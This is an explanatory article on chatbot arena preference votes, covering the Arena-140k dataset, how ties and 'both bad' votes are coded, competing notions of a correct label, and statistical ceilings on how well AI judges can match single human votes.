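# Human preference votes in chatbot arenas as an evaluation target without a correct answer

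## What a chatbot arena records

A chatbot arena is a website where members of the public compare replies from AI chatbots without knowing which chatbot wrote which reply. A visitor types a request, two models answer it side by side, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site pools the votes to rank the models. Researchers also use the votes to test AI programs that grade replies automatically. Unlike a multiple-choice exam, an arena has no list of right answers, only votes, so it is unclear what a vote, or a program that tries to predict it, could be right or wrong about.

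### How a battle runs

Each comparison is called a battle. The visitor starts by writing any request. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024), the paper that introduced the best-known arena, explains that the platform sets no prompts in advance so that requests will resemble real use. The platform then picks two models, labels them "Model A" and "Model B" and shows their replies side by side. A visitor who cannot decide after one exchange can keep chatting with both models until one seems better. The visitor then votes with one of four buttons, which pick A, pick B, declare a tie or reject both replies as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

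According to Arena's *FAQ*, the ranking excludes votes cast after the voter has seen the models' names, as well as votes from a separate mode in which people choose the two models themselves. Chiang and colleagues also used keywords to filter out conversations that contain the name of a model or its maker, since a chatbot that mentions its maker is no longer anonymous.

Voters compare two replies instead of marking each out of ten. Chiang and colleagues reasoned that nobody could hold so many voters to one grading scheme, and that picking the better of two replies doesn't require one. The drawback is that each voter applies a personal standard. Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide which answer "best fits your needs". One voter wants a short answer, another wants a thorough one, and a third checks the facts.

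Other arenas use variations of this format. In Compar:IA, which the French government runs, users can also declare a tie. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of Compar:IA's French-language votes, found that 72% of the votes with a winner came from random pairs of models and 19% from pairs that users had selected.

### From research project to company

Chatbot Arena opened in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By January 2024 it had collected about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people. It changed its name to LMArena later that year, became a company in April 2025 and has operated as Arena since January 2026.

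The arena has grown a great deal since. In January 2026, LMArena (2026) announced a $150 million funding round and claimed more than 5 million monthly users. Arena's *$100M in eight months* reported over 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly visitors by June. Constantin (2026), covering the same milestone for The Next Web in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, put the number of comparisons at "more than 10 million", which is hard to reconcile with the company's much higher figure.

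The money comes from a service, on sale since September 2025, that gives AI laboratories and other firms detailed analyses of how their models perform with Arena's users. Arena works with laboratories whose models it ranks, including OpenAI, Google and xAI. In October 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to UA.News' *Arena raises $200M at a $3.1B valuation*, which cites TechCrunch.

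### Arena-140k

Arena publishes a small part of what it collects. The most relevant release here is arena-human-preference-140k (Arena-140k), a set of text battles from 2025 with the full wording of prompts and replies. That text is needed to test whether an AI program would have voted the same way as the human voter. An older public log is much larger, with 1,799,991 battles from April 2023 to August 2024, but it contains no prompt or reply text, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) notes of the data it uses.

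LMArena's release post gives the collection period as 17 April to 25 July 2025, inclusive. The "140k" in the name is rounded. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) reports 135,634 votes on 53 models and dates the last to 24 July, a day before LMArena's end date. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, an entry in a catalogue of evaluation data, lists the same 53 models but only 128,287 items, with no explanation for the missing 7,347. The same statistic may therefore differ slightly depending on whether it is computed from the catalogue or the original release.

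Each row of the data is one vote. The table below shows two invented rows. A tenant asks for a short, firm email to a landlord who is keeping the deposit because of a scuffed floor. Model A writes ninety plain words, and Model B writes three times as many, with headings and a paragraph on tenancy law. The tenant votes for A, then asks for a friendlier version and likes neither new attempt.

| Field | What it holds | First vote | Second vote |
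|---|---|---|---|
| `id` | Number of the vote | 501 | 502 |
| `evaluation_session_id` | Number of the session | 77 | 77 |
| `evaluation_order` | Place of the vote in the session | 1 | 2 |
| `model_a`, `model_b` | The two models | P and Q | R and S |
| `conversation_a`, `conversation_b` | The current exchange with each model | The request and each email | "Make it friendlier" and each rewrite |
| `full_conversation` | The current exchange and everything before it | The first exchange | Both exchanges |
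| `winner` | The vote | `model_a` | `both_bad` |
| `conv_metadata` | Counts of length and formatting | A short and plain, B long with headings | Both short and plain |
| `category_tag` | Type of request | Instruction following | Instruction following |
| `is_code` | Whether the conversation involves code | No | No |

None of these fields records the reason for the vote. The entry is `model_a` whether the tenant liked A's brevity, distrusted what B said about the law, or never finished reading B.

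Since 27 May 2025, the site has let people continue a conversation after voting. An evaluation session is one such continuous conversation, and a vote's evaluation order is its place in that session (first, second, and so on). After each vote, the platform draws two new models and gives both the winning reply as part of the conversation so far. In the example, models R and S each had to rework an email that P wrote, so the voter was comparing two revisions of P's email. After a tie or a "both bad" vote, there is no winning reply, so each new model receives the reply from its own side of the screen.

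About 70% of the votes in Arena-140k are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. LMArena assumes that one person casts all the votes in a session. It counts each session only once when describing the data, so that a few very active users do not dominate, but it counts every vote when computing the ranking, which noticeably shifts some models' scores.

In the battles from the new site, slightly more than half of the prompts are in English, and the rest are in over a hundred other languages. A language model tags prompts by category, such as mathematics, creative writing and instruction following, and about a third carry the tag "hard prompts". When LMArena replaced that model with a stricter one, the share of instruction-following prompts fell sharply, mostly because of the new labeller rather than a change in what people asked. To choose the replacement, LMArena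 compared candidates with "gold" labels, which it produced by asking four large models and accepting a tag if at least two of them agreed on it.

### One prompt, one vote

Almost every prompt in an arena gets only one vote, from the person who wrote it. No other tenant, landlord or lawyer judges the tenant's email. According to Stanford AIMS Lab, arena prompts are also "almost never reused across pairs", so there is no record of how P's email would have compared with a third model's answer to the same request.

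Each arena battle is judged by only one person, which is unusual for data that people use as a standard. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses an earlier set of arena battles and MT-Bench, a fixed list of questions on which people compared models' replies. With duplicates removed, the arena data has 32,980 prompts and 32,980 comparisons. MT-Bench has 2,396 comparisons from 160 contexts, and several people's judgments could be combined into a majority vote, which is impossible with a single arena vote. Researchers can recruit more people to judge a battle afterwards. Chiang and colleagues had experts re-judge 160 battles, but this was a separate experiment on a small sample, and the experts had to guess what the original writer wanted.

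The tenant who wrote the prompt has an advantage there, because he or she knows how angry the email ought to sound. Whether this makes the tenant's vote right, or only a well-informed report of the tenant's own taste, depends on what "right" means, and the data don't settle that.

### Four buttons, several codings

The `winner` field holds one of four labels, but most analyses need a number, so analysts have to choose how to convert the labels before they compute any statistics.

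Stanford AIMS Lab scores a win as 1, a tie as 0.5, and a loss or a "both bad" vote as 0. The two models' scores in a battle normally add up to 1, but a "both bad" vote counts as a loss for both models, so their scores add up to 0.

Many studies discard votes without a winner. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) kept only the Arena-140k battles with one exchange, a first vote, a clear winner and a moderate length, which left 65,636 of 135,634. *What Wins a Vote?* also drops ties, but when a French conversation has several votes with a winner, it keeps the last one. Another approach, which *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes and questions, counts a draw as half a win for each model, and so pulls their ratings together as if the voter had declared them equally good. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* keeps all four outcomes as separate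 categories.

The coding of votes without a winner can change a reply's average score. *DIAL* (2026), a study of AI graders, reports the raw counts for 7,738 older arena battles: 2,771 votes for reply A, 2,659 for reply B, 814 ties and 1,494 "both bad". Nearly 30% of the votes have no winner. Reply A averages 0.51 whether one drops those votes or counts each as half a win. Under Stanford's coding, reply A averages 0.41 and reply B 0.40, so both seem to lose more often than they win. *DIAL* excluded the votes without a winner and reached the same broad conclusions when it treated ties as half wins, which is not very surprising because the average changes so little between those two codings.

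A more fundamental reason to keep "both bad" votes separate from ties is that they compare the replies with a standard in the voter's head, while votes for A or B compare the replies with each other. In Chen and colleagues' simple model, the voter has a threshold *r*, perceives the replies as having qualities *q*<sub>a</sub> and *q*<sub>b</sub>, and presses "both are bad" when both qualities fall below *r*. On this account, the rate of "both bad" votes can rise even if the chatbots don't change, because the threshold has risen or because voters have begun to notice more flaws.

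Their data fit that account. They took 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Within the same pair, the share of "both bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs met often in both years, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. The extra "both bad" votes replaced votes with a winner, while the share of ties held steady. Among the votes that did have a winner, the stronger model of a pair kept winning the same share in 2024. The rise also appears when they follow the same voter over time. Harder prompts could explain some of it, since without the text they could control only for features such as language, topic and difficulty tags, but the rise remained with every control they had.

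This means that a score that counts "both bad" votes as losses would have fallen month after month for these models, even though the models themselves had not changed. Dropping those votes removes most of that drift, but it also removes voters' only way to record that even the better reply was bad.

### AI judges and the two uses of votes

Votes take time to collect, and a company comparing two versions of its own product may have none, so many developers ask an AI model to judge which of two replies is better. Han and Kim gave five such judges the same instructions: read the request and both replies, justify the choice briefly, and end with A, B or tie. Each judge saw every battle twice, with the replies in opposite order, because a reply's position can sway the verdict. If the two verdicts picked different models, Han and Kim counted the battle as a tie. Depending on the judge, the two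 verdicts matched in 78.5% to 89.4% of battles.

Unlike a human voter, an automated judge can evaluate the same battle any number of times. In *DIAL*, a single battle has up to 42 verdicts from 21 judges and at most one from a person.

Arena votes are used both to rank models and to score judges. Rankings pool a great many battles statistically, so a careless or eccentric vote does limited harm unless other votes share its fault. To score judges, researchers treat each vote as the correct answer for its battle. *JudgeProfile* (2026), for example, takes 4,000 pairs of replies from Arena-140k and uses the recorded human preference as the label for each. Han and Kim, who scored their five judges on another 4,000 battles from the same release, warn that this label "is a single vote from one user". If that user preferred the reply that most readers would think worse, every competent judge is marked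 wrong on that battle.

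## Four things a correct answer could be

When a judge and a voter disagree about a battle, whether the judge is wrong depends on what counts as the correct verdict. It could be at least four things: the vote as cast, what the voter would prefer on reflection, what most people in some population would prefer, or whichever reply is better by a stated standard, such as factual accuracy. The four often agree, so it is easy to switch from one to another without noticing.

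### Reference labels and ground truth

Scoring a judge requires a reference label to compare its verdict with. This label can come from a voter, an expert, an answer key or another AI model. Ground truth is a stricter standard, because it must be correct regardless of what any voter or judge says, just as 17 + 25 is 42 even if every voter chooses 43.

*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), a study of how far to trust AI judges on individual items, uses both kinds of label. The label comes from an objective answer key on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, and from the human vote on Chatbot Arena battles. The study counts an error whenever the majority of a panel of judges disagrees with the label, although an error on MMLU is a wrong answer and one on Chatbot Arena is only a disagreement with a voter.

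*JudgeProfile* marks whether each label is a recorded human preference or came with a benchmark. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead computes a model's true win rate from Arena votes, "which we treat as ground truth." That is reasonable if the win rate means how often these users voted for the model, but it doesn't follow that each vote was correct.

### The four candidates

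The vote as cast is the easiest answer to define. The right verdict on the tenant's two emails is A because the tenant clicked A, and the only possible errors are clerical, such as a software bug that alters a row. Arena-140k contains this answer for every battle. But this definition makes every vote correct, including one from somebody who clicked at random to find out the models' names. A judge that scores well against such labels is good at predicting clicks. That may be useful, but a judge that fails to predict a careless click hasn't necessarily misjudged the emails.

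The voter's considered preference is what the same person would choose after reading both replies to the end and thinking about them. The voter still decides which reply is better, so no expert can overrule a considered taste for short emails. But the vote can be wrong by this standard, because the voter may have rushed, misclicked or skipped a paragraph. The standard could allow more or less reflection. Here it means careful thought using what the voter already knows, which for most tenants doesn't include legal training. Arena data can't reveal a considered preference, since the voter clicks once and the site doesn't present the same pair again.

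The correct answer could be the population's preference, which requires a stated group of people who each read both replies. The vote share *p* is the fraction who would prefer the first reply. Leaving ties aside, the majority verdict is the first reply if *p* > ½ and the second if *p* < ½, and there is none if *p* = ½. Because the group as a whole decides, a sincere and well-considered vote can still be in the minority. That vote is an error only if somebody presents it as the majority's verdict. The share is more informative than the verdict, since shares of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same verdict.

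A vote share is meaningful only for a named population. Arena's own visitors are an obvious choice, but Chiang and colleagues expected them to be mainly hobbyists and researchers eager to try the latest models. The group also changes over time, as Chen and colleagues note, so a vote share needs a date. The people voting also need a specific question. Readers of the tenant's emails could say which one they would send themselves, which one suits an angry tenant, or which kind of email chatbots ought to write. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, point out that pairwise comparisons don't let people separate a personal preference from a view of the public good. In an arena, one vote for A shows only that at least one person preferred A.

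The last candidate is the reply that better meets a stated standard, such as containing fewer false claims or having code that passes more tests. Anyone competent to apply the standard can judge which reply that is. The voter has no special say, and even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Researchers can apply a standard to the text in Arena-140k afterwards, but the votes don't record the result. *What Wins a Vote?* likewise says that rankings don't directly measure factual accuracy or technical capability, and Compar:IA describes its own ranking in similar terms.

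A standard also has to be precise enough for people to judge replies by it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote in a survey about how an AI model should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. These all lead to the same answer for a sum, but they could favour different replies to a disputed question in nutrition.

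### Three battles

Three invented battles show where the candidates give different results. In the first, a user asks how to split a restaurant bill of €86.40, plus a 10% tip, among four people. Reply A is warm and funny and gives €24.76 each. Reply B is curt and gives the correct amount, €23.76. The user votes for A.

In the second, a user wants a poem for a grandmother's eightieth birthday. Reply A rhymes and jokes about the candles, while reply B is quieter and doesn't rhyme. Both are good, and the user votes for B.

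In the third, a user asks whether a painkiller is safe to take with blood-pressure tablets. Reply A confidently says yes. Reply B says the combination can be risky and recommends asking a pharmacist. Suppose B is right, but the user can't check and votes for A.

| Candidate | Restaurant bill | Birthday poem | Painkiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as cast | A | B | A |
| Considered preference | B, if the user redoes the sum and cares about it | Perhaps B, perhaps nothing settled | Probably still A |
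| Population's preference | Depends on how many people check | Possibly close to an even split | May be A among the public and B among pharmacists |
| Standard of factual accuracy | B | No verdict | B |

In the bill example, the vote probably doesn't match what the voter wanted. Somebody who asks what to pay presumably wants the right amount and would switch to B if they noticed the mistake. But a visitor who was testing chatbots for charm might spot the error and still choose A, and B would then be the correct answer only by the standard of accuracy.

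A voter can want a correct answer, fail to notice that the chosen one is wrong, and so vote against their own standard. *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023) had participants compare ChatGPT's answers to programming questions with human answers from Stack Overflow. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 34.82% of the time, and 77.27% of the ChatGPT answers they preferred were incorrect. Yet ten of the twelve participants named correctness as the main factor in their preference. They overlooked wrong information in ChatGPT's answers 39.34% of the time, which the study attributes to how comprehensive, well-articulated and human the answers seemed. These error rates are for the ChatGPT of 2023 and shouldn't be applied to current models, but voters could still overlook errors in any model that makes them.

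The poems have no such hidden mistake, so factual accuracy doesn't favour either one. The user's liking for the quieter poem may be the only reason to choose it. A stricter standard could produce a winner. If the grandmother likes only poems that rhyme, A is better, but her taste sets that standard and a critic who counts the rhymes only applies it. In principle, there is also a vote share. If *p* were 0.52 among poetry readers, a narrow majority would prefer A, but it would be odd to say that the other 48% had made a mistake.

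Reflection doesn't correct the medical vote. The user can reread both replies and still find A clearer and more reassuring, because they don't know enough to spot the flaw. If reflection included everything a pharmacist knows, the user would probably choose B, but the considered preference would then amount to a standard of accuracy. Polling pharmacists would have a similar effect. Their majority is good evidence about drug safety because of their training, and it wouldn't be if they were all misinformed.

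Chiang and colleagues encountered both the bill problem and the poem problem when they had experts re-judge arena battles. The experts spent three to five minutes on each comparison, using a search engine to look for factual errors. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts that "don't have a ground truth answer", where either reply could be defended as better, and most of the remaining gap between experts and ordinary voters to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The experts' labels therefore reflect both their checks for accuracy and their own preferences. The experts were graduate students at Berkeley, so on a medical question they would have had little more authority than any careful person with a search engine.

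### The argument that a vote has no ground truth

The case for saying that preference votes have no ground truth can be set out in four premises:

1. A label is ground truth only if it is correct independently of what any voter or judge says.
2. An arena asks people which reply they prefer.
3. What people prefer depends on them as well as on the replies, so two people can read the same pair with equal care and differ without either being mistaken.
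4. The arena names no population and states no standard that would select one verdict as the correct one.

It follows that no verdict on an arena battle is ground truth, and that the vote is only a reference label.

The first premise is a definition. The second fits Arena's instructions to voters. It also fits Chiang and colleagues' division of AI model tests into those that rely on ground truth and those that rely on human preferences, which include Chatbot Arena. The fourth premise describes the site.

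The argument depends mostly on the claim that careful readers can disagree without either being wrong. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) supports a similar claim by citing several earlier studies, which found that comparison with a single label is an ill-defined task because people apply different criteria and disagree. This is convincing for the poems but less so for the bill, where one of two readers who disagree may not have done the sum.

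Even if we grant all four premises, the conclusion is too broad. The premises show that the two replies alone don't determine which one is better, but there could still be facts about people that make a vote right or wrong. The tenant may have firmly preferred short emails long before seeing either reply, and would still have that preference after clicking the wrong button. The argument applies to the question "which reply is better?" only when the question doesn't name a person, a population or a standard.

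One objection to the argument is that the vote should count as the truth about the tenant's preferences, because nobody knows them better than the tenant does. But knowing that they prefer A doesn't make the tenant an authority on whether A is the better email, still less on whether it is right about tenancy law. The objection also assumes that the tenant had a preference before the site asked for one. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute that assumption for the human judgments developers use to train chatbots, and they intend their criticism to cover evaluation too.

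A response can reflect one of four things. A non-attitude is an answer from someone who has no opinion and responds because the task demands it. A constructed preference is put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A measurement artefact comes from the form of the question, as when one person takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. The fourth is a genuine preference, which tends to stay stable over time and across equivalent wordings, and to predict what people actually choose. The idea of constructed preferences draws on decades of psychology research, including experiments in which people chose A over B in a direct comparison but scored B higher on a numerical scale.

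Ghafouri and colleagues also analysed two existing datasets of human ratings. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority's classification of harm for 18.6% of prompts. That is a large effect, but harm is the kind of value-laden question on which they expect attitudes to be weak or missing. They accept that many comparisons, especially those with a clear difference in quality, probably reflect stable preferences. But their results show that voters have little authority when they have no preference to report, and the click alone doesn't distinguish their votes from the others.

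Many arena prompts plainly have correct answers, which raises another objection. Researchers try to identify these prompts. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) uses a language model to sort exchanges by whether the reply requires a subjective judgment. It counts definitions, calculations and technical explanations as verifiable, and opinions, creative writing and advice as subjective.

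However, a prompt with a correct answer doesn't always have a correct vote. If only one reply gets the bill right, it should win on accuracy. If both get it right, or both make the same mistake, they are equally accurate, and the user has to decide on tone or length. The painkiller question is also hard to classify, since it asks for both facts and advice. Reply B could be right about the risk and still be needlessly alarming, so checking the facts settles only part of the comparison.

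The objection from slips is better. A vote can be a mistake only if there is something for the voter to be mistaken about, and some votes are mistakes. That is a good reason to believe that at least some voters have considered preferences in some battles. But it is hard to tell slips apart from other votes.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people chose which of two replies they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them repeated some of their judgments without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample was small, and some of the remaining 32% may have moved to "about the same" instead of switching sides. Because "slightly better" choices were inconsistent, the study tested models only on the "much better" comparisons. Arenas record both strong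 and slight preferences for model A's reply as `model_a`.

A changed choice could mean a slip on the first day, a slip on the second, a change of mind, or no settled preference. Ghafouri and colleagues also allow for weak preferences. Somebody who chooses A in 75% of contexts has a real but weak preference for A, and no single click would count as a slip from it. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* supposes that some arena users vote carelessly or at random, and concedes that such votes are hard to detect individually. A random click doesn't report the voter's preference, so it isn't a false report of it.

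If the correct answer is the vote as cast, we can't say that a voter chose badly, because there is nothing beyond the click to compare the vote with. The considered preference provides a correct answer only if the voter has a settled preference, and arenas don't record whether the voter has one.

The vote share has a correct value for any fixed population, date and question, and so does the majority verdict unless *p* is exactly one half. Arenas don't record these values either. A stated standard has a correct answer whenever it favours one reply. Accuracy favours one reply for the bill and the painkiller, but not for the poems. The votes don't include that answer either, but someone with the right knowledge can often work it out from the text.

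### Gold labels where several ratings are defensible

Outside arenas, evaluators often handle disagreement by merging several ratings of each item, typically by majority, into one "gold label". Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* that this can impose a single correct answer on items that have several. A task is indeterminate when some of its items have more than one correct response. This can happen because the instructions are ambiguous and give too little information to single out one reading, or because they are vague about where to draw a line.

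Their example asks whether the sentence "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as an affectionate name for a Green Bay Packers fan and answer no. A Dutch reader may know it as a slur from the Second World War and answer yes. Guerdan and colleagues call the set of answers that are correct on at least one reasonable reading the valid response set, which here is {yes, no}. Standard scoring measures how often a model's answer equals the gold label. They would count how often the answer belongs to the valid response set:

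Standard score = P(answer = gold label)

True performance = P(answer ∈ valid response set)

The difference can change which judge of preferences looks better. Imagine 100 battles, each with a majority vote from several readers. In 50, only one verdict is defensible, and the majority chooses it. In the other 50, either verdict is defensible, but most readers choose the longer reply. Judge X makes ten mistakes on the first 50 and, like most readers, tends to choose the longer reply. Judge Y makes no mistakes on the first 50 but often chooses the shorter reply in the other 50.

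| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Matches on the 50 clear battles | 40 | 50 |
| Matches on the 50 open battles | 50 | 20 |
| Score against gold labels | 90% | 70% |
| Score against valid response sets | 90% | 100% |

Gold labels favour X, even though every mistake in the example is X's. The 2024 paper also offers a way to put bounds on true performance when nobody knows the full response sets. An evaluator who knows only that half of the battles are open can conclude that Y's true performance is between 70% and 100%, since Y's 30 mismatches could all be real mistakes or all be harmless. An evaluator who knows which battles are open can see that none of the mismatches is on a clear battle. Guerdan and colleagues used synthetic data to show that gold labels understate true performance, and that the gap widens as more items become indeterminate. The simulation shows what follows from their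 definitions but doesn't measure how common such items are.

Their later paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), separates three reasons why human ratings vary. Raters may interpret the task differently, they may have lapses of attention, or they may have to choose one option when they consider several reasonable. The third reason is an effect of the usual format, called forced choice, which allows only one selection. The alternative is to ask for a response set, which includes every option the rater considers reasonable.

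They write the relation between the two formats as *O* = *F*(*Eθ\**). Here *θ\** is the distribution of response sets that raters would give if they were careful, *E* adds their lapses, *F* describes how they choose one option from a set, and *O* is the distribution of forced choices that the evaluator sees. Different values of *θ\** can produce the same *O*. Suppose that 70 of 100 readers choose a birthday poem that rhymes and 30 choose a quieter one. It might be that 70 found only the rhyming poem acceptable and 30 found only the quieter one acceptable. It could also be that 30 accepted only the rhyming poem, 20 accepted only the quieter one, and 50 thought either was fine, of whom 40 clicked on the rhyming poem. The gold label is the same in both cases, but in the second case 70 of the 100 readers would have accepted the quieter poem.

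The final version of that paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), tests the consequences on 11 real rating tasks with nine commercial language models as judges. For each task, an evaluator can choose a judge by its agreement with forced-choice ratings, which is the standard method, or with response sets. Judges chosen by the standard method performed up to 31% worse than those chosen using response sets. The earlier version reported 34%, based on five models and a single task of rating toxic language. Both figures are worst cases, so the typical loss may be much smaller. The framework also assumes that a judge should match careful response sets, so an evaluator who only wants to predict forced choices has less reason to switch.

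The framework covers pairwise comparisons, but in an arena the gold label is one person's forced choice. The tie button helps a little. Guerdan and colleagues note that a yes-or-no question loses nothing if raters have a "maybe" option and instructions to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. Arenas give no such instruction about ties, so a tenant who would happily send either email might click "tie", or might click A because it is slightly shorter.

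## What one vote per prompt can and cannot show

Suppose the correct verdict on a battle is the one most people would give. An arena vote records only one person's choice. To work out how much we can learn from it, we can treat the voter as someone picked at random from the population. Leaving aside ties and "both bad" votes, let *p* be the share of people who would choose the first reply after seeing both. The vote then goes to the first reply with probability *p* and to the second with probability 1 − *p*. If *p* is 0.7, about three votes in ten go to the second reply even when everyone votes carefully.

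*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (Inoshita, 2026) uses the same model for the labels people give to emotions in text. Those probabilities also depend on whom researchers ask and how they ask.

### Two worlds with the same votes

Two hypothetical worlds each have many thousands of prompts and a pair of replies to each prompt. In the divided world, on every prompt, 70% of people prefer the first reply. In the unanimous world, everyone prefers the first reply on 70% of the prompts, and nobody prefers it on the rest. An arena in each world picks prompts at random and collects one vote on each.

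In both worlds, each vote has the same 70% chance of going to the first reply, so the votes alone can't show which world they came from, no matter how many there are.

The best score a judge can achieve differs between the two worlds. In the divided world, the judge can't predict which voter will turn up, so it can do no better than choose the first reply every time and be right 70% of the time. In the unanimous world, a judge can also score 70% this way, without reading the replies, but one that recognises the exceptions can be right every time.

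A second, independent vote on each prompt would distinguish the divided world from the unanimous one. In the divided world, each voter chooses the first reply with probability 0.7, so two voters both choose it with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose the second with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. They therefore agree 58% of the time, compared with 100% in the unanimous world.

| | Divided world | Unanimous world |
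|---|---|---|
| Single votes for the first reply | 70% | 70% |
| Highest accuracy a judge can reach | 70% | 100% |
| How often two voters agree | 58% | 100% |

A single disagreement would be enough to rule out the unanimous world, but arena battles don't have a second voter who could disagree.

### The ceiling and its bracket

The ceiling is the highest expected accuracy that any predictor could reach against single votes. In a battle with vote share *p*, a judge that picks the first reply is right with probability *p*, and a judge that picks the second is right with probability 1 − *p*. The best choice is whichever is larger. Averaged over all battles (the average is written E), the ceiling is

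*c* = E[max(*p*, 1 − *p*)]

Inoshita defines the same quantity as a minimum error rate, which is 1 − *c*.

Two voters agree if both choose the first reply, with probability *p*², or both choose the second, with probability (1 − *p*)². Their average agreement is

*a* = E[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²]

Knowing *a* isn't enough to calculate *c*, but it does put limits on it. Let *m* be the majority's share in a battle, so that *m* is at least ½ and 1 − *m* is no larger than *m*. Then

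*m*² + (1 − *m*)² ≤ *m*² + *m*(1 − *m*) = *m*

The left side is the voters' agreement in that battle, and the right side is the best possible accuracy. Averaging over battles gives *a* ≤ *c*.

For the upper limit, a little algebra shows that twice the agreement in a battle, minus one, equals (2*m* − 1)². Averaging gives 2*a* − 1 = E[(2*m* − 1)²]. The average of a set of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so 2*a* − 1 ≥ (2*c* − 1)². Rearranging, and adding the lower limit, gives

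*a* ≤ *c* ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

If two voters agree 81% of the time, the ceiling is therefore between 0.81 and about 0.89. The lower value applies if voters are unanimous in 62% of battles and evenly split in the other 38%, and the upper value applies if every battle splits about 89 to 11. Distinguishing these cases by agreement alone requires at least four votes per battle, because the rate at which three voters all agree follows from the rate at which two do.

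Single votes can put a lower limit on the ceiling but never an upper one. On any battle, a judge's chance of matching the vote is either *p* or 1 − *p*, so its expected accuracy can't exceed *c*. If a judge scores 90% on a large set of votes it wasn't trained on, the ceiling must be at least about 90%, which would rule out the divided world. But a judge that never scores above 70% doesn't rule out the unanimous world, since it may have failed to predict the exceptions.

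The votes must be held out because a judge that has seen them could memorise them, including those nobody could have predicted. A judge can also beat the ceiling by luck on a small test, and the best of fifty judges is more likely to have done so than one picked in advance.

The ceiling also depends on what information the judge has. Suppose everyone in the divided world has a fixed taste, so that the same 70% of people always choose the first reply. A judge that is given only the text still can't predict more than 70% of votes correctly, but one that is also given the voter's identity could predict them all.

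### Agreeing with people more than they agree with each other

A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. In the divided world, a judge that always picks the first reply matches 70% of votes, while two voters match only 58% of the time. The judge does better because it always sides with the majority, while a randomly chosen voter is in the minority 30% of the time.

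*Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) used simulations to show that a model can agree with annotators more than they agree with each other. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random as one of two classes, and both had the same probability of choosing each class for a given item. A simple model then learned from a mixture of their labels. Across 100 runs, the average F1 score (a measure of how well two sets of labels match) was 0.67 between the model and the annotators and 0.58 between the two annotators. The model did better because it always chose the more likely label.

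The result held under many other conditions, including when annotators had different thresholds for the same label, but it could fail when the model lacked information that mattered to them. Agreement between people is still a useful guide to how well a model can do, since the two tended to rise and fall together in the simulations.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports how often people agreed with each other and with GPT-4 about which reply was better. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared replies from six models to the 80 questions in MT-Bench, and GPT-4 judged replies to the same questions. Leaving out ties, two people agreed 81% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 63% and 66%.

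GPT-4 could have scored higher than people by being good at guessing the majority's choice, so its score doesn't mean that it judged the replies better than they did. If *a* is 0.81, the ceiling is between 0.81 and 0.89. GPT-4's score would raise the lower limit to 0.85, leaving room for an improvement of at most about four points.

This estimate is rough because the two percentages come from different sets of comparisons. The 85% leaves out cases where GPT-4 declared a tie or changed its verdict when the replies swapped places, and those may have been harder to judge. The samples are also fairly small, with 859 comparisons for GPT-4 and 479 for people. If the comparisons were independent, the four-point gap would have a standard error of about two points.

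On a separate sample of about 3,000 arena votes, GPT-4 matched the voter 87% of the time when ties were left out. Each battle had only one voter, so there is no figure for how often arena voters agree with each other. The paper's claim that GPT-4 reaches "the same level of agreement between humans" therefore has direct support only on MT-Bench.

Both sets of results are from 2023 and involve models that differed widely in quality. GPT-4's agreement with people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. This suggests that the ceiling also depends on which models are compared, since people are more likely to agree when one reply is much worse. A ceiling measured on one set of models therefore shouldn't be reused for another.

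More recently, *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) found the same pattern with images instead of chat. Four people and an AI judge scored 168 images. Agreement between pairs of people averaged 0.531 on weighted kappa, a scale that corrects for chance and gives partial credit for near misses. The judge's agreement with each person ranged from 0.532 to 0.581, and its agreement with their majority verdict was 0.729. The paper concludes that a fifth human wouldn't be more reliable than the judge for this task.

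### Checking calibration with single votes

Single votes are enough to test whether a judge's stated probabilities are right on average, which is what calibration requires. Suppose a judge gives the first reply a 70% chance of winning in each of 1,000 battles. If the judge is well calibrated, the first reply should get 700 votes, give or take 30. No battle needs a second vote, because the average of the single votes estimates the first reply's average chance of winning across all 1,000.

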